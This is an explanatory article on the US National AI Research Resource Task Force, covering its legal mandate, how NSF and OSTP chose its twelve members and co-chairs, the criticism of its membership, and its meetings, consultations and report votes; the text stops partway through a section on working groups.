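# The NAIRR Task Force: who sat on it, who chaired it and how NSF and OSTP convened it

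## What the Task Force was for and what the law required

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force was a twelve-member committee that planned a shared national supply of computing power, data, software and training for researchers and students working on artificial intelligence. Congress ordered its creation in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Two agencies convened the Task Force and launched it on 10 June 2021: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research and many academic supercomputers, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the part of the White House that advises the President on science. The Task Force published its final report in January 2023. Its role was to advise, and it had no power to build or run the NAIRR.

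### The shortage of computing power and data

By 2020 academic researchers could not afford to train the most advanced AI models. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, co-directors of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), wrote in HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020) that Google had used nearly $1.5 million worth of computing to train Meena, a chatbot it announced that year. Most companies could not afford that for a single project either. Researchers also lacked data, since industry and government controlled most of the large collections. Etchemendy said in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) that someone at a college in a state like Kansas had no way to do this kind of research.

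The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018 to advise on AI strategy, estimated in its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) that the computing for a leading-edge model cost tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li cited an estimate of $5 million to $10 million for GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. A well-funded laboratory could perhaps have afforded the lowest of these figures, but according to Li, no American university had ready access to computing on the scale of the highest.

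The commissioners expected the gap to shift American research toward applied, market-driven work and to weaken universities as places of training. They also reported a funding shortage that a shared computer would not fix: in 2018 NSF funded $165 million of core AI research and left another $185 million in highly rated proposals unfunded.

The Task Force later added an argument about who gets to do AI research. In its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), it noted that Hispanic students earned 7 percent of the AI doctorates awarded to US residents in 2020 and Black students earned 2 percent, while Hispanic people made up 18.9 percent of the population and Black people 13.6 percent. It argued that uneven access to computing and data had contributed to this lack of diversity. The doctorate figures alone cannot establish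 that, because many other factors affect who enters and finishes a doctoral program.

### From a Stanford proposal to an act of Congress

Li and Etchemendy began their campaign in 2019, when they organized the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to sign a joint letter to the President and Congress. On 28 March 2020 they published a call for a government-led task force, drawn from academia, government and industry, to establish what they called a National Research Cloud, which would give users affordable computing and secure access to government data. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) reports that the universities sent the letter in 2019, but Li and Etchemendy wrote that they had held it back because of the pandemic. Their account is more reliable because they organized the letter.

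The National Security Commission made a very similar proposal the same month and cited Stanford's in a footnote. It asked Congress to create a task force, led jointly by NSF and OSTP, that would deliver a roadmap within 180 days, and to provide $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot. The commission's staff attached draft legislation. Several of its phrases remain in the law, including most of the definition of the NAIRR as a system offering "access to compute resources, co-located with" AI-ready data, along with educational tools and user support.

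Two future members of the Task Force therefore had some part in its origins. Li's part is well documented. She had publicly asked for such a body more than a year before she joined it, and had helped organize workshops for a 2019 research roadmap from the Computing Community Consortium, a computer scientists' group. The Computing Community Consortium (2021) reported that it and its parent association gave "significant input" to the drafters of the 2020 Act. Andrew Moore's part is less clear. He was one of the commission's fifteen members while serving as chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, a post mentioned in VentureBeat's *Tech execs urge Washington to accelerate AI adoption for national security* (2020). The commissioners issued their recommendations jointly, and no evidence links him personally to the one on the NAIRR.

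On 4 June 2020 Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich introduced a bill to create the task force, and Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced a House version. Portman gave three reasons in Nextgov's *Congress Inches Closer to Creating a National Cloud for AI Research* (2020): China's advances, the Senate AI Caucus's concerns about American leadership, and appeals from constituents who wanted the resource for research. At the end of June more than twenty companies, universities and nonprofit groups endorsed the bill, including Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia, several of which sell the cloud computing or chips that such a resource would need. Google, Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI, which also backed the bill, each employed someone the co-chairs later appointed to the task force.

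The proposal became law as a small part of the annual defense bill. On 1 July 2020 Representative Kendra Horn included it in an amendment creating a National AI Initiative. The House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage* (2020) records that the amendment was based mainly on a separate bill from March. CSET's *Legislative Roundup* (2020) lists the Task Force among the provisions of the defense bill that the House passed on 21 July by 295 votes to 125. President Trump vetoed the final bill. The House overrode the veto on 28 December, and the Senate did so on 1 January 2021 by 81 votes to 13, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*. The Act became law that day. *National AI Research Resource Task Force*, a set of slides from September 2021 by the Task Force's first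 co-chairs, Parker and Gianchandani, misprints the date as 1 January 2020.

Congress changed the commission's proposal considerably before settling on the final text. The middle column below follows the House bill, the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020), and the last column follows the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes.

| | Commission's proposal, March 2020 | House bill, June 2020 | Law, January 2021 |
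|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Federal, academic and commercial experts, in no fixed number | Twelve: four federal, four university, four private | Twelve, with the same split |
| Time for the work | 180 days | Six months to an interim report, three more to a final one | Twelve months, then six |
| Pilot program | Five years, with $25 million for the first | None | None |
| Staff | Unspecified | Agency staff, plus outside hires if wanted | Agency staff |
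| Pay for outside members | Unspecified | Travel expenses, with no rule on pay | Travel expenses and no pay |
| Civil and disability rights groups | Absent | Absent | On the list of bodies to consult |

The law gave the members twice as much time as the House bill would have, and about three times as much as the commission had proposed. The commission had wanted a pilot to start once the roadmap was finished, but the law required only the plan. The House bill called for an assessment of privacy and civil liberties, and Congress added "civil rights" to that phrase before the provision became law.

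### The rules for choosing members

The Task Force's legal basis is section 9415 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. It works fairly well as a set of instructions to the conveners. The directors of NSF and OSTP, or people they designate, serve as the co-chairs. If NSF has no director, the chair of the National Science Board takes that place. The co-chairs then select the members "from among technical experts in artificial intelligence or related subjects", and must fill the seats as follows:

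- four from the interagency committee that coordinates federal AI work, with the co-chairs themselves counting toward the four;
- four from institutions of higher education;
- four from private organizations.

The co-chairs held two of the federal seats and had wide discretion in filling the Task Force's other ten. Congress did not prescribe a nomination process or require anyone else to confirm their choices. It also did not define a private organization, so a cloud company, a start-up and a nonprofit institute all qualified. Every seat, however, required technical expertise.

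The co-chairs had 120 days from enactment, until 1 May 2021, to appoint the members, and announced their names forty days after that deadline. Members were appointed for the life of the Task Force, and the co-chairs were to fill any vacancy in the same way as the original seat. The eight members from outside government received travel expenses and a daily allowance but no pay, so they needed employers or circumstances that let them give the time. The co-chairs could borrow staff with AI expertise from OSTP, NSF or any other agency whose head agreed.

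A second law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, governed how the members worked. It sets rules for federal advisory committees, which advise the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that such a committee must file a charter defining its mission and duties, give notice of its meetings and follow rules on opening them to the public. Its membership must be balanced in "the points of view represented and the functions to be performed". According to the General Services Administration (GSA), the charter lapses after two years unless the government renews it or another law sets a different term.

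Section 9415 does not mention the 1972 Act, although the section before it, on a separate National AI Advisory Committee, does. NSF and OSTP applied the Act anyway. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) described the new body as a federal advisory committee. NSF invoked the Act in its *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Notice of Meeting* (2021), which gave the public more than a month's notice of the first meeting, on 28 July. The Act mattered for the choice of members as well as for openness. Under section 9415 alone, the co-chairs could have given all four private seats to companies hoping to sell computing to the NAIRR. The Act's requirement for balanced membership was the main legal obstacle to that, but a weak one, because the method of securing balance varies.

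### The plan, the consultations and the deadlines

Congress gave the Task Force two jobs: to investigate whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap for establishing and sustaining one. Formally the first question was open. Yet Congress required the roadmap whatever the answer, and the nine parts it prescribed all take for granted that somebody will build the resource:

1. goals, and measures of success;
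2. a plan for ownership and administration, including which agency or organization should be responsible;
3. a model of governance for setting direction and allocating resources;
4. the technical capabilities needed, from computing and curated datasets to secure access, teaching tools and a user portal;
5. the barriers to using high-quality government data, with solutions;
6. security requirements, and a framework for controlling access;
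7. requirements on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
8. a plan for keeping the resource going, with federal money and private partners among the means;
9. the roles of the agencies, and milestones.

"Ownership" here means responsibility and accountability for deploying and developing the NAIRR, including providing staff, not legal title to the machines. The members could therefore propose a system whose hardware belonged to many different institutions.

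While preparing the plan, the Task Force had to consult fifteen listed parties. Most were federal: NSF, OSTP, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Director of National Intelligence, the General Services Administration, and the departments of Energy, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. The others were the National Academies, private industry, universities, "civil and disabilities rights organizations", and anyone else the Task Force considered appropriate.

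Industry, universities and rights organizations all had a right to be heard, but only industry and universities also had seats. The co-chairs could have given a rights group one of the seats for private organizations if they had found a technical expert there, but none of the twelve people they announced came from such a group. Without a seat, rights groups could comment but not draft or vote. The law also didn't require a minimum number of meetings with the organizations consulted or a response to what they said. The members decided how much weight to give those comments, and they also assessed the privacy and civil rights requirements.

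An interim report was due to Congress and the President within twelve months of the last appointment, and the final report within six months of the interim one. The co-chairs' delay in making the appointments therefore pushed back all the later dates without putting the reports in breach of the law. At the launch, the White House planned for the reports to be submitted in May and November 2022. The Task Force was to end 90 days after submitting its final report, and its records would then pass to the National Archives. Congress made no provision for the members to oversee how their plan was carried out.

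## Choosing the co-chairs and filling the twelve seats

### The co-chairs and their successors

The co-chairs had to be chosen first because the law left the selection of the other ten members to them. The directors of OSTP and NSF could have taken the role themselves, but both agencies designated someone else. OSTP named Lynne Parker, the country's deputy chief technology officer and the director of the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinated federal AI work from within OSTP. NSF named Erwin Gianchandani, whom Nextgov's *White House Forms Team to Develop Blueprint for National AI Infrastructure* described at the launch as a deputy assistant director of the foundation.

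Sources give different titles for the two co-chairs, mainly because Gianchandani changed jobs. By the first meeting, seven weeks after the launch, he was NSF's senior advisor for translation, innovation and partnerships, according to the White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021). The Task Force's final report lists a later post, assistant director for technology, innovation and partnerships. At the first meeting, he went through the lessons of several federal pilots that had given publicly funded AI researchers access to commercial cloud computing.

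Gianchandani served for three meetings. At the end of the third, on 25 October 2021, he said he had moved to a new role in the NSF director's office and was handing over to Manish Parashar, as the White House reported. Parashar headed NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure and led the foundation's wider support for research computing. The agencies use "cyberinfrastructure" to mean the computers, networks, data, software and staff that research depends on. Parashar already knew the work, because he had briefed the members in August on ways to own and govern a shared resource. He also had a closer interest in the outcome than Gianchandani, since his office supported the kind of systems the NAIRR might combine.

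Parker left in August 2022, between the interim and final reports. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a senior policy advisor in the office Parker had directed, replaced her and co-chaired the last three of the eleven meetings. In all, fourteen people held the twelve seats. The other ten members stayed to the end, but both of the people who had chosen them left before the vote on the final report.

### The original members

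Parker and Gianchandani sorted the members by type of seat in their September 2021 slides, and the table follows their grouping.

| Seat | Member | Affiliation at the launch | Relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Lynne Parker (co-chair) | OSTP | Federal AI policy; robotics |
| Government | Erwin Gianchandani (co-chair) | NSF | Funding of computing research; cloud access pilots |
| Government | Frederick Streitz | Department of Energy | Large-scale scientific computing |
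| Government | Elham Tabassi | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Trustworthy AI; standards; evaluation of biometric systems |
| University | Julia Lane | New York University | Economics; research use of confidential government data |
| University | Fei-Fei Li | Stanford University | Deep learning and computer vision |
| University | Michael Norman | University of California, San Diego | Supercomputing; computational astrophysics |
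| University | Dan Stanzione | University of Texas at Austin | Operation of academic supercomputers |
| Private organization | Daniela Braga | DefinedCrowd | Data for training AI systems |
| Private organization | Mark Dean | Retired; formerly IBM and the University of Tennessee, Knoxville | Computer hardware design |
| Private organization | Oren Etzioni | Allen Institute for AI | AI research, especially on language |
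| Private organization | Andrew Moore | Google | Machine learning; commercial cloud AI |

The Daniela on the list is Daniela Braga, not Daniela Rus of MIT, who was never a member. *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (Wright, 2021) reproduces NSF's announcement, which has the same twelve names as the White House's. The two announcements differ only in which co-chair comes first, as each agency listed its own at the top.

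Neither announcement explains how the co-chairs found their candidates. In the same release, the White House promised a public call for nominations to the National AI Advisory Committee, a separate body that was to advise on AI policy in general, but mentioned no such call for the Task Force. The closest thing to an account of the search is Gianchandani's remark, reported in Tech Brew's *What's on tap for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, that the Task Force had tried to identify people with experience in bias and fairness.

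### The missed deadline

The announcement on 10 June came 40 days after the legal deadline of 1 May. The appointments seem to date from the same day as the announcement, since Braga's company issued a press release on 10 June, *DefinedCrowd Founder and CEO appointed as Member* (2021), saying she "was appointed today".

The agencies gave no reason for the delay when they announced the names. The change of administration on 20 January, nineteen days into the 120 that the law allowed, may have caused it, though that is a guess. The delay had little practical effect. If the members had been appointed on 1 May 2021, the interim report would have been due by 1 May 2022. The Task Force published it on 25 May 2022, about two weeks before the deadline set by the later appointments.

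### How balanced the membership was

The White House described the task force as having "equal representation from government, academia, and private sector organizations", which is correct by the law's three categories. But those categories are broad, and the members chosen from each represented only part of it.

Serving company executives held two of the four private seats. Braga had founded DefinedCrowd and ran it, and Moore ran AI products at Google Cloud. Etzioni was chief executive of a nonprofit research institute. Dean had retired, so he fits awkwardly in a category that the U.S. Code defines as "representatives from private organizations". On a strict reading, the co-chairs appointed only three of the four such representatives the law called for. Dean's two former employers were IBM and a public university, and Parker and Gianchandani mentioned only IBM when they placed him in the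 private group. The final report lists no affiliation under his name.

They also gave the large vendors only one seat, which went to Google. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia had all endorsed the original bill but did not get a seat.

The university seats tended to go to people who had run large shared computers. Stanzione was executive director of the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and Norman had directed the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which had an interim head by August 2021. Streitz, who held a government seat, also had a background in large-scale scientific computing. The White House listed him under the Department of Energy, and the NAIRR Task Force later listed him as chief computational scientist at Lawrence Livermore, one of the department's national laboratories. These three made up a quarter of the original members, and Parashar became the fourth member with such a background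 when he joined.

All four universities were big research institutions, and nobody on the Task Force held a post at a less wealthy college. This gap is more serious than the number of supercomputing specialists, because the main argument for the NAIRR was that students and researchers at less wealthy colleges had no way to do this work. Officials from Alabama A&M and Jackson State, two historically Black universities, spoke as guests at the August 2021 meeting. They could tell the members what a small institution needs, but they had no vote on the plan.

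By the Federal Advisory Committee Act's test of balance, the membership was weaker on points of view than on functions. The AAU, an association of research universities, notes that such committees typically include "public stakeholders" along with scientists, academics and industry representatives, but the Task Force had no public stakeholders. The Federal Register (2022) describes the members' expertise as covering AI research, including research on trustworthy AI, and research computing, including data and data privacy. That expertise matched most of the nine parts of the plan that Congress wanted. The match was worst for the assessment of privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, since no member came from a civil rights group. DefinedCrowd's press release mistakenly placed Braga in a group drawn partly from "civil and disabilities rights organizations", an error that probably came from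 the law's list of bodies to consult.

### Employers with something to gain

Several members worked for organizations that the plan could benefit. Google sells cloud computing. Livermore and the Texas and San Diego centers run supercomputers and could become resource providers, which supply computing, data or services through the NAIRR. Braga's company, since renamed Defined.ai, now says on its page for the same announcement that it hosts a leading online marketplace for AI data, tools and models. Stanford, New York University and the Allen Institute employed researchers who might use the resource. The federal agencies also had a stake, because the plan had to recommend one agency or organization to run the NAIRR, and NSF was an obvious candidate.

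Some of these employers also tried to influence the plan by answering the first request for information, a July 2021 notice open to anyone. The 84 respondents included Google, Lawrence Livermore and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, so Moore, Streitz and Li were weighing submissions from their own institutions. It was proper for these institutions to answer a public notice, and the Task Force published the responses.

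The task force members had no money to spend and no contracts to award. An executive from Google could argue that the NAIRR should include commercial clouds, but could not direct contracts to Google. Members could still help a whole class of firms or supercomputing centers by arguing for one type of supplier. That choice was worth a lot of money, since the final plan set aside $2.25 billion over six years for the resources themselves.

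Section 9415 contains no rule on conflicts of interest. NSF has a general one, described in its *Advisory Committees*, which makes federally registered lobbyists ineligible for its advisory committees. That kind of rule does not exclude an executive or center director who is not a lobbyist but whose organization may want to sell to the government or win its grants.

Whether the stricter safeguards applied to the eight members from outside government depended on their legal status. Outsiders on a federal advisory committee usually serve as either special government employees or representatives. Special government employees give their personal expert judgment. They come under most federal ethics law and generally have to disclose financial interests and stay out of matters that directly affect an employer. Representatives speak for an outside group and are exempt from most of those restrictions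 because they are expected to argue for the group's interests.

It is not clear which of these the eight members were. The law's phrase "representatives from" does not settle this, because Congress also used it for the four government members, some of whom were ordinary federal employees and so under ethics law in any case. Congress may have used the phrase only to specify where members should come from. It also asked for "technical experts", which sounds more like people chosen for their own judgment. And if the private members were representatives in the ethics sense, it is hard to say whom Dean represented.

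The Task Force's charter might settle the members' status, since charters often state it. NSF had to file one because the U.S. Code (2024) defines advisory committees to include a task force "established by statute" to advise the President or an agency, so the 1972 Act applied whether or not section 9415 mentioned it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a charter must go to the agency's head, its committees in the House and Senate, the General Services Administration and the Library of Congress. NSF's notice of the first meeting gives the Task Force's committee code as 84629. Even so, no charter, balance plan (the document in which an agency explains how it will secure a range of views) or statement of the members' ethics status appears to be available online.

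Copies may well survive in those offices' files or in the National Archives, which was to receive the Task Force's records. Until someone retrieves them, outsiders cannot tell whether Moore, Stanzione or Braga had to disclose financial interests or recuse themselves from any discussion. The U.S. Department of Commerce, by contrast, has published the charter of the National AI Advisory Committee (*National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, 2024).

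### Criticism of the selection

The main published complaint came in a letter that 27 civil rights, technology policy and research groups sent to OSTP's leaders, including Parker, on 13 July 2021, two weeks before the first meeting. The American Civil Liberties Union published the letter as *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy* (2021). The groups wrote that the Task Force "once again lacks any civil rights representation". "Once again" referred to the National Security Commission on AI, which they described as mostly technologists, business leaders and academics. They asked for places on task forces and advisory boards, and said that public comment periods were not enough.

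The letter's first complaint is plainly true. Its broader claim, that no member's work had focused on algorithmic bias, civil rights and liberties, or accountability in AI, is harder to accept as it stands, mostly because of Tabassi. NIST's *Speaker Biographies*, from her time on the Task Force, describe her as the leader of the agency's program on trustworthy and responsible AI, with a background in evaluating biometric systems. She could reasonably count as a member who worked on accountability. But developing standards for AI systems is different from speaking for people those systems have harmed, and she held a government seat. NIST's *ITL Chief of Staff Elham Tabassi to serve* (2021) announced that she would "represent the U.S. Government".

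Congress was partly responsible, because it limited membership to technical experts in AI or related subjects. A civil rights lawyer with no technical background would probably not have qualified. That doesn't fully excuse the co-chairs, because people who knew both the technology and its effects on civil rights were available. The Task Force later took advice from Deborah Raji of the Mozilla Foundation, Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute and Harlan Yu of Upturn, who was one of the two contacts named in the July letter.

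The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, repeated the complaint in a joint comment on 1 October. Data & Society had also signed the July letter. The institutes objected mainly to the project itself, arguing that the government would have to license the NAIRR's infrastructure from the large technology companies that already dominated AI, so a program meant to spread access would strengthen those companies. They urged the Task Force to recommend against shared infrastructure. They also called the National Security Commission "very conflicted", pointing to its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and to its members from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Moore sat on both the Commission and the Task Force, so the same worry applies to at least one Task Force seat.

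Their argument rests on the premise that nobody independent of the big platforms could build and maintain enough computing power in the near future. Stanzione, Norman and Streitz came from universities and national laboratories that had been running very large machines for years, which was evidence against that premise. The two institutes partly answered this by writing that the companies also supply the tools and working environments in which researchers do AI, which a university's supercomputer does not replace. Even so, these appointments meant that the member from Google was not the only one on the Task Force with experience of supplying computing at scale.

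This is also the best reason for appointing people who run such systems despite their interests. Gianchandani told Tech Brew that one of the two priorities was working out how to "stitch together" existing resources. Directors of computing centers know what a machine costs, how soon it becomes outdated, how to divide its time among competing projects and how many support staff its users need. Congress had asked for a plan that covered most of these points. A committee with no operators would have had to get this information from them as witnesses, who do not vote. That is a reason to have some operators on the committee, but not to leave out a rights expert.

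Congress set different membership rules for the National AI Advisory Committee in the same Act. The U.S. Code lists civil rights and disability rights organizations among the sources of that committee's members and requires the Secretary of Commerce to seek recommendations from Congress, industry, nonprofits and scientists. In November 2021 the ACLU (2021) and seven other groups, most of them signers of the July letter, asked the Secretary to appoint people with civil rights experience. NIST's membership list includes Janet Haven of Data & Society. The November letter may have helped, but the law already provided for members from civil rights organizations.

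The criticism did not change the Task Force's membership. The only two vacancies were the co-chairs' seats, and officials from NSF and OSTP filled both. In January 2022, four sponsors of the original bill, Senators Portman and Heinrich and Representatives Eshoo and Gonzalez, raised a milder version of the concern with the agencies. Edwards (2022), in *Lawmakers Urge Federal Officials to Staff National AI Research Resource Task Force*, reports their worry that the work would suffer without staff, especially people who knew how AI resources could support "ethical and safe AI". They wanted the agencies to supply that expertise through the staff.

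## Meetings, working groups, outside advice and votes

The Task Force did its official business at eleven public meetings, all online, between 28 July 2021 and 13 January 2023. Seven came before the interim report and four after it. The numbers of outside speakers in the table come from the lists in the Task Force's final report.

| | Date | Main business | Outside speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 July 2021 | Mandate, timeline and proposed working groups | 2 |
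| 2 | 30 August 2021 | Purpose of the NAIRR; ways to own and govern it | 10 |
| 3 | 25 October 2021 | Draft recommendations on computing and governance | 10 |
| 4 | 13 December 2021 | Drafts on data, test facilities and user tools | 6 |
| 5 | 16 February 2022 | Drafts on security, civil rights and privacy, and technical integration | 6 |
| 6 | 8 April 2022 | Draft of the interim report | 5 |
| 7 | 20 May 2022 | Vote on the interim report | 0 |
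| 8 | 25 July 2022 | Start of the implementation plan | 6 |
| 9 | 12 September 2022 | Access, allocation of resources and unsettled topics | 4 |
| 10 | 21 October 2022 | Pilot, sensitive data and choice of a lead agency | 0 |
| 11 | 13 January 2023 | Vote on the final report | 0 |

The final report dates the second meeting to 20 August. The table uses 30 August, the date given twice in the White House's *Readout of the Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2021), which appeared within two months of the second meeting.

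### The co-chairs and the support staff

The co-chairs ran the meetings and decided the order of the work. The White House reported that at the first meeting Parker explained what Congress had asked for and Gianchandani led the members' discussion. By September 2021 Parker and Gianchandani had a schedule for taking up the parts of the plan in turn, with eight working groups to draft them. According to the agenda and slides for the February 2022 meeting, Parker led the sessions on private partnerships and on the outline of the interim report. Parashar led the session on measuring the NAIRR's success, took the public's questions, and presented draft recommendations in two sessions. The co-chairs therefore helped write the plan as well as running the meetings, which gave their agencies more influence over it than two seats out of twelve would suggest.

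Most of the support staff came from the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), part of the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses. The final report lists twelve "staff and contributors", of whom eight were from STPI, two from its parent institute and two from federal coordination offices. This seems to conflict with section 9415, which, in the text on FindLaw, requires a staff of "detailees", meaning employees on loan from federal agencies. The Task Force may have regarded the institute's people as contributors rather than staff, but its list does not separate the two.

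STPI's researchers did analysis as well as logistics. In February 2022 three of them briefed the members on possible partners for the NAIRR. For computing, they compared building new machines, sharing federally funded ones and using commercial clouds. Commercial clouds would be quick to launch and would keep up with new technology, but would reinforce researchers' reliance on for-profit suppliers. AI Now and Data & Society had raised much the same objection in October 2021.

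### From charge questions to report text

In a regular cycle, outside experts spoke about a subject at one public meeting, a working group of members drafted recommendations on it, and the full Task Force discussed the draft at the next meeting. For example, experts on governance spoke in August 2021, and the Task Force discussed the governance draft in October.

Each group started with a list of charge questions it had to settle. The technical integration group had six, including how to track usage across many separate systems and what staff the NAIRR would need. The security group met weekly on Zoom, studied an existing secure facility for government data and put its preliminary recommendations into a two-page overview.

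The groups also interviewed people outside the public meetings. On 26 January 2022 the group on privacy and civil rights spoke to Crawford, Yu and Aaminah Norris of the Algorithmic Justice League. The integration group heard from a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory and from Ian Ferreira of Core Scientific, a company with its own portal for combining private and commercial clouds.

In February each of the last three groups had an hour to present its draft and discuss it with the other members. The security group brought a list of unresolved questions, such as who would formally approve the system for operation and how to log users' activity without threatening academic freedom. The meeting was scheduled for seven hours, with ten minutes near the end for public questions. The weekly calls were not among the eleven public meetings, so outsiders could see what a group proposed but had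 little way of knowing which ideas it had rejected.

The schedule left prospective users little time to influence the drafts. Information officers from two historically Black universities spoke in August 2021, but the panel on users' perspectives did not meet until February 2022. The panel included researchers from Morehouse College and Florida A&M, which are also historically Black. It met after the last three groups had presented and nine days before the groups had to submit their recommendations.

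At the same meeting, Parker presented a timetable for turning the groups' work into the interim report:

- 16 February: public meeting on the last three drafts
- 25 February: working groups submit their recommendations
- 18 March: members receive a first draft of the report
- 28 March: members return their comments
- 8 April: public meeting on the draft
- 15 April: members receive a third draft
- 20 April: members return their comments
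- 13 May: members receive the final draft
- later in May: vote and submission

The drafters had three weeks to combine the work of eight groups into one document. The timetable does not name them, though the co-chairs and the STPI staff are the most likely candidates. Parker had made the job easier by proposing the same structure for every section: why the subject mattered, how the group had studied it, the evidence, and then numbered findings and recommendations. Members had ten days to comment on the first draft and five days to comment on the third. The Task Force held the public meeting on 8 April as planned, voted on 20 May and published the report on 25 May.

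The members then turned to how the NAIRR should be built and paid for. At the ninth meeting they went back over data hosting, governance and the services to offer at launch "to ensure consensus among the members", according to the White House's *Readout of the Ninth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2022). At the tenth they agreed on the merits of an optional pilot, according to the White House (2022). The final report includes one, although Congress had not asked for it.

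### Experts and written comments

The directors of NSF and OSTP wrote in their letter introducing the final report that the Task Force had "engaged with 65 experts". The report itself lists 68 people: 49 speakers at meetings and 20 experts whom members consulted separately, with Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician of the United States, on both lists. The directors did not explain their lower figure.

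The speakers included at least one person close to the project's critics. In December 2021, danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, spoke on the privacy and civil rights panel, about ten weeks after the institute had objected to the project.

The lists omit some of the fifteen parties that Congress told the Task Force to consult. Nobody is listed as affiliated with the Defense, Justice or Homeland Security departments, the General Services Administration, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence or the National Academies. Some of the federal bodies may have joined an interagency dialogue in mid-2022. The White House's *Readout of the Eighth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2022) mentions the dialogue but doesn't name the participants. No disability rights organization appears among the experts or the respondents to either request for information.

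The first request drew 84 responses. OSTP and NSF issued it on 23 July 2021 and later moved the deadline from 1 September to 1 October, which gave people ten weeks to respond. They asked six questions, including what the NAIRR could build on, what part private companies should play and what might limit its ability to widen access. The first two working groups, on computing and governance, had little more than three weeks with the full set of responses before the members discussed their drafts on 25 October, so the timing suited the later groups better.

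OSTP and NSF (2022) issued the second request with the interim report on 25 May 2022, asking for comments on the report's findings and particularly on ways to carry out its recommendations. People had only five weeks to respond this time. The final report lists 24 respondents but states that the Task Force reviewed 23 responses, the figure that the White House had given that August. Ten of the 24 had also answered the first request. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the ACLU answered only the first. The shorter period probably explains some of the drop in responses, and organizations that had already commented had less reason to write again.

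### The listening session

The Task Force also held a public listening session on Thursday 23 June 2022, scheduled for two hours in the Federal Register (2022). The Benton Institute's *Public Listening Session Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* listed a two-minute limit for speakers and noted that the agencies might not be able to hear everyone. Of the 74 people who registered, 13 said they wanted to speak, but only 48 people attended and eight spoke, three of them from civil society or advocacy groups. The session ended after about 55 minutes. The White House counted 43 members of the public, so the 48 may include five officials or staff, though that is a guess.

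The session ended early, which suggests that nobody missed a turn for lack of time. Eight short statements can't have added much to the written comments. But the low turnout is poor evidence that the public approved of the plan or didn't care about it, because the session fell on a working afternoon, four weeks after the announcement, and people could still send written comments for another week. It is even weaker evidence of how interested students and researchers at small colleges were, since they are unlikely to follow notices in the Federal Register.

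It is also hard to tell how much this input changed the plan, since no point-by-point reply to the comments appears to be available.

### The two votes

The vote on the interim report was the only item on the task force's agenda on 20 May 2022. The report evidently passed, since it was published five days later, but no vote count appears to be available.

The vote on the final report took place five weeks later than planned. The National Science Foundation had announced it for 7 December 2022, but cancelled the meeting in *Notice; Cancellation of meeting* (2022), published the day before the meeting was due, and gave no reason. In a further notice, it set aside one hour on 13 January 2023.

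Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* reported that "a majority" of the Task Force approved the report that day, which could mean a narrow or a unanimous vote. No minutes recording the tally, dissents or absences appear to be available online. Minutes should exist, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to keep detailed records of who attended and what they concluded. Any copies should be with the Task Force's other records at the National Archives.

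The members disagreed about at least one recommendation. The White House had described them as working toward consensus, but in the final report they recommended "by majority opinion" that NSF run the NAIRR, without giving a vote count. A count would be especially useful because an NSF official held one of the twelve votes. In October the members were still discussing what qualities the lead agency should have. No published evidence connects their disagreement to the postponement from December, though it might have been the cause.

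### The report deadlines

The interim report was on time. The final report was due six months later, by 25 November 2022. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023) announced its release on 24 January 2023, 60 days late.

Since at least April 2022, the agencies had planned to finish after the deadline. That month, the White House's *Readout of the Sixth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2022) gave May for the interim report and December for the final one. In the NAIRR Task Force's interim report, the directors promised the roadmap in "about 6 months" in their letter, while the summary gave the end of the year. The vote was planned for 7 December, twelve days after the deadline. Postponing it added 37 days, and the release came eleven days after the vote.

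Section 9415 set no penalty for lateness, but the delay meant that the report went to a new Congress, which had convened on 3 January. The Task Force then had 90 days left, until about 24 April 2023. Nextgov reported that its plans after the report's release included briefing Congress.

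## How the members' expertise and interests shaped the plan

No published minutes show which member argued for what, so the best evidence of influence comes from comparing the working groups' drafts with the final report. The slides for the February 2022 meeting name the members of three of the eight groups:

- technical integration: Norman, who led it, with Stanzione, Dean and Li;
- security and access: Tabassi, Lane and Moore;
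- privacy, civil rights and civil liberties: Braga, Etzioni, Parashar and Streitz.

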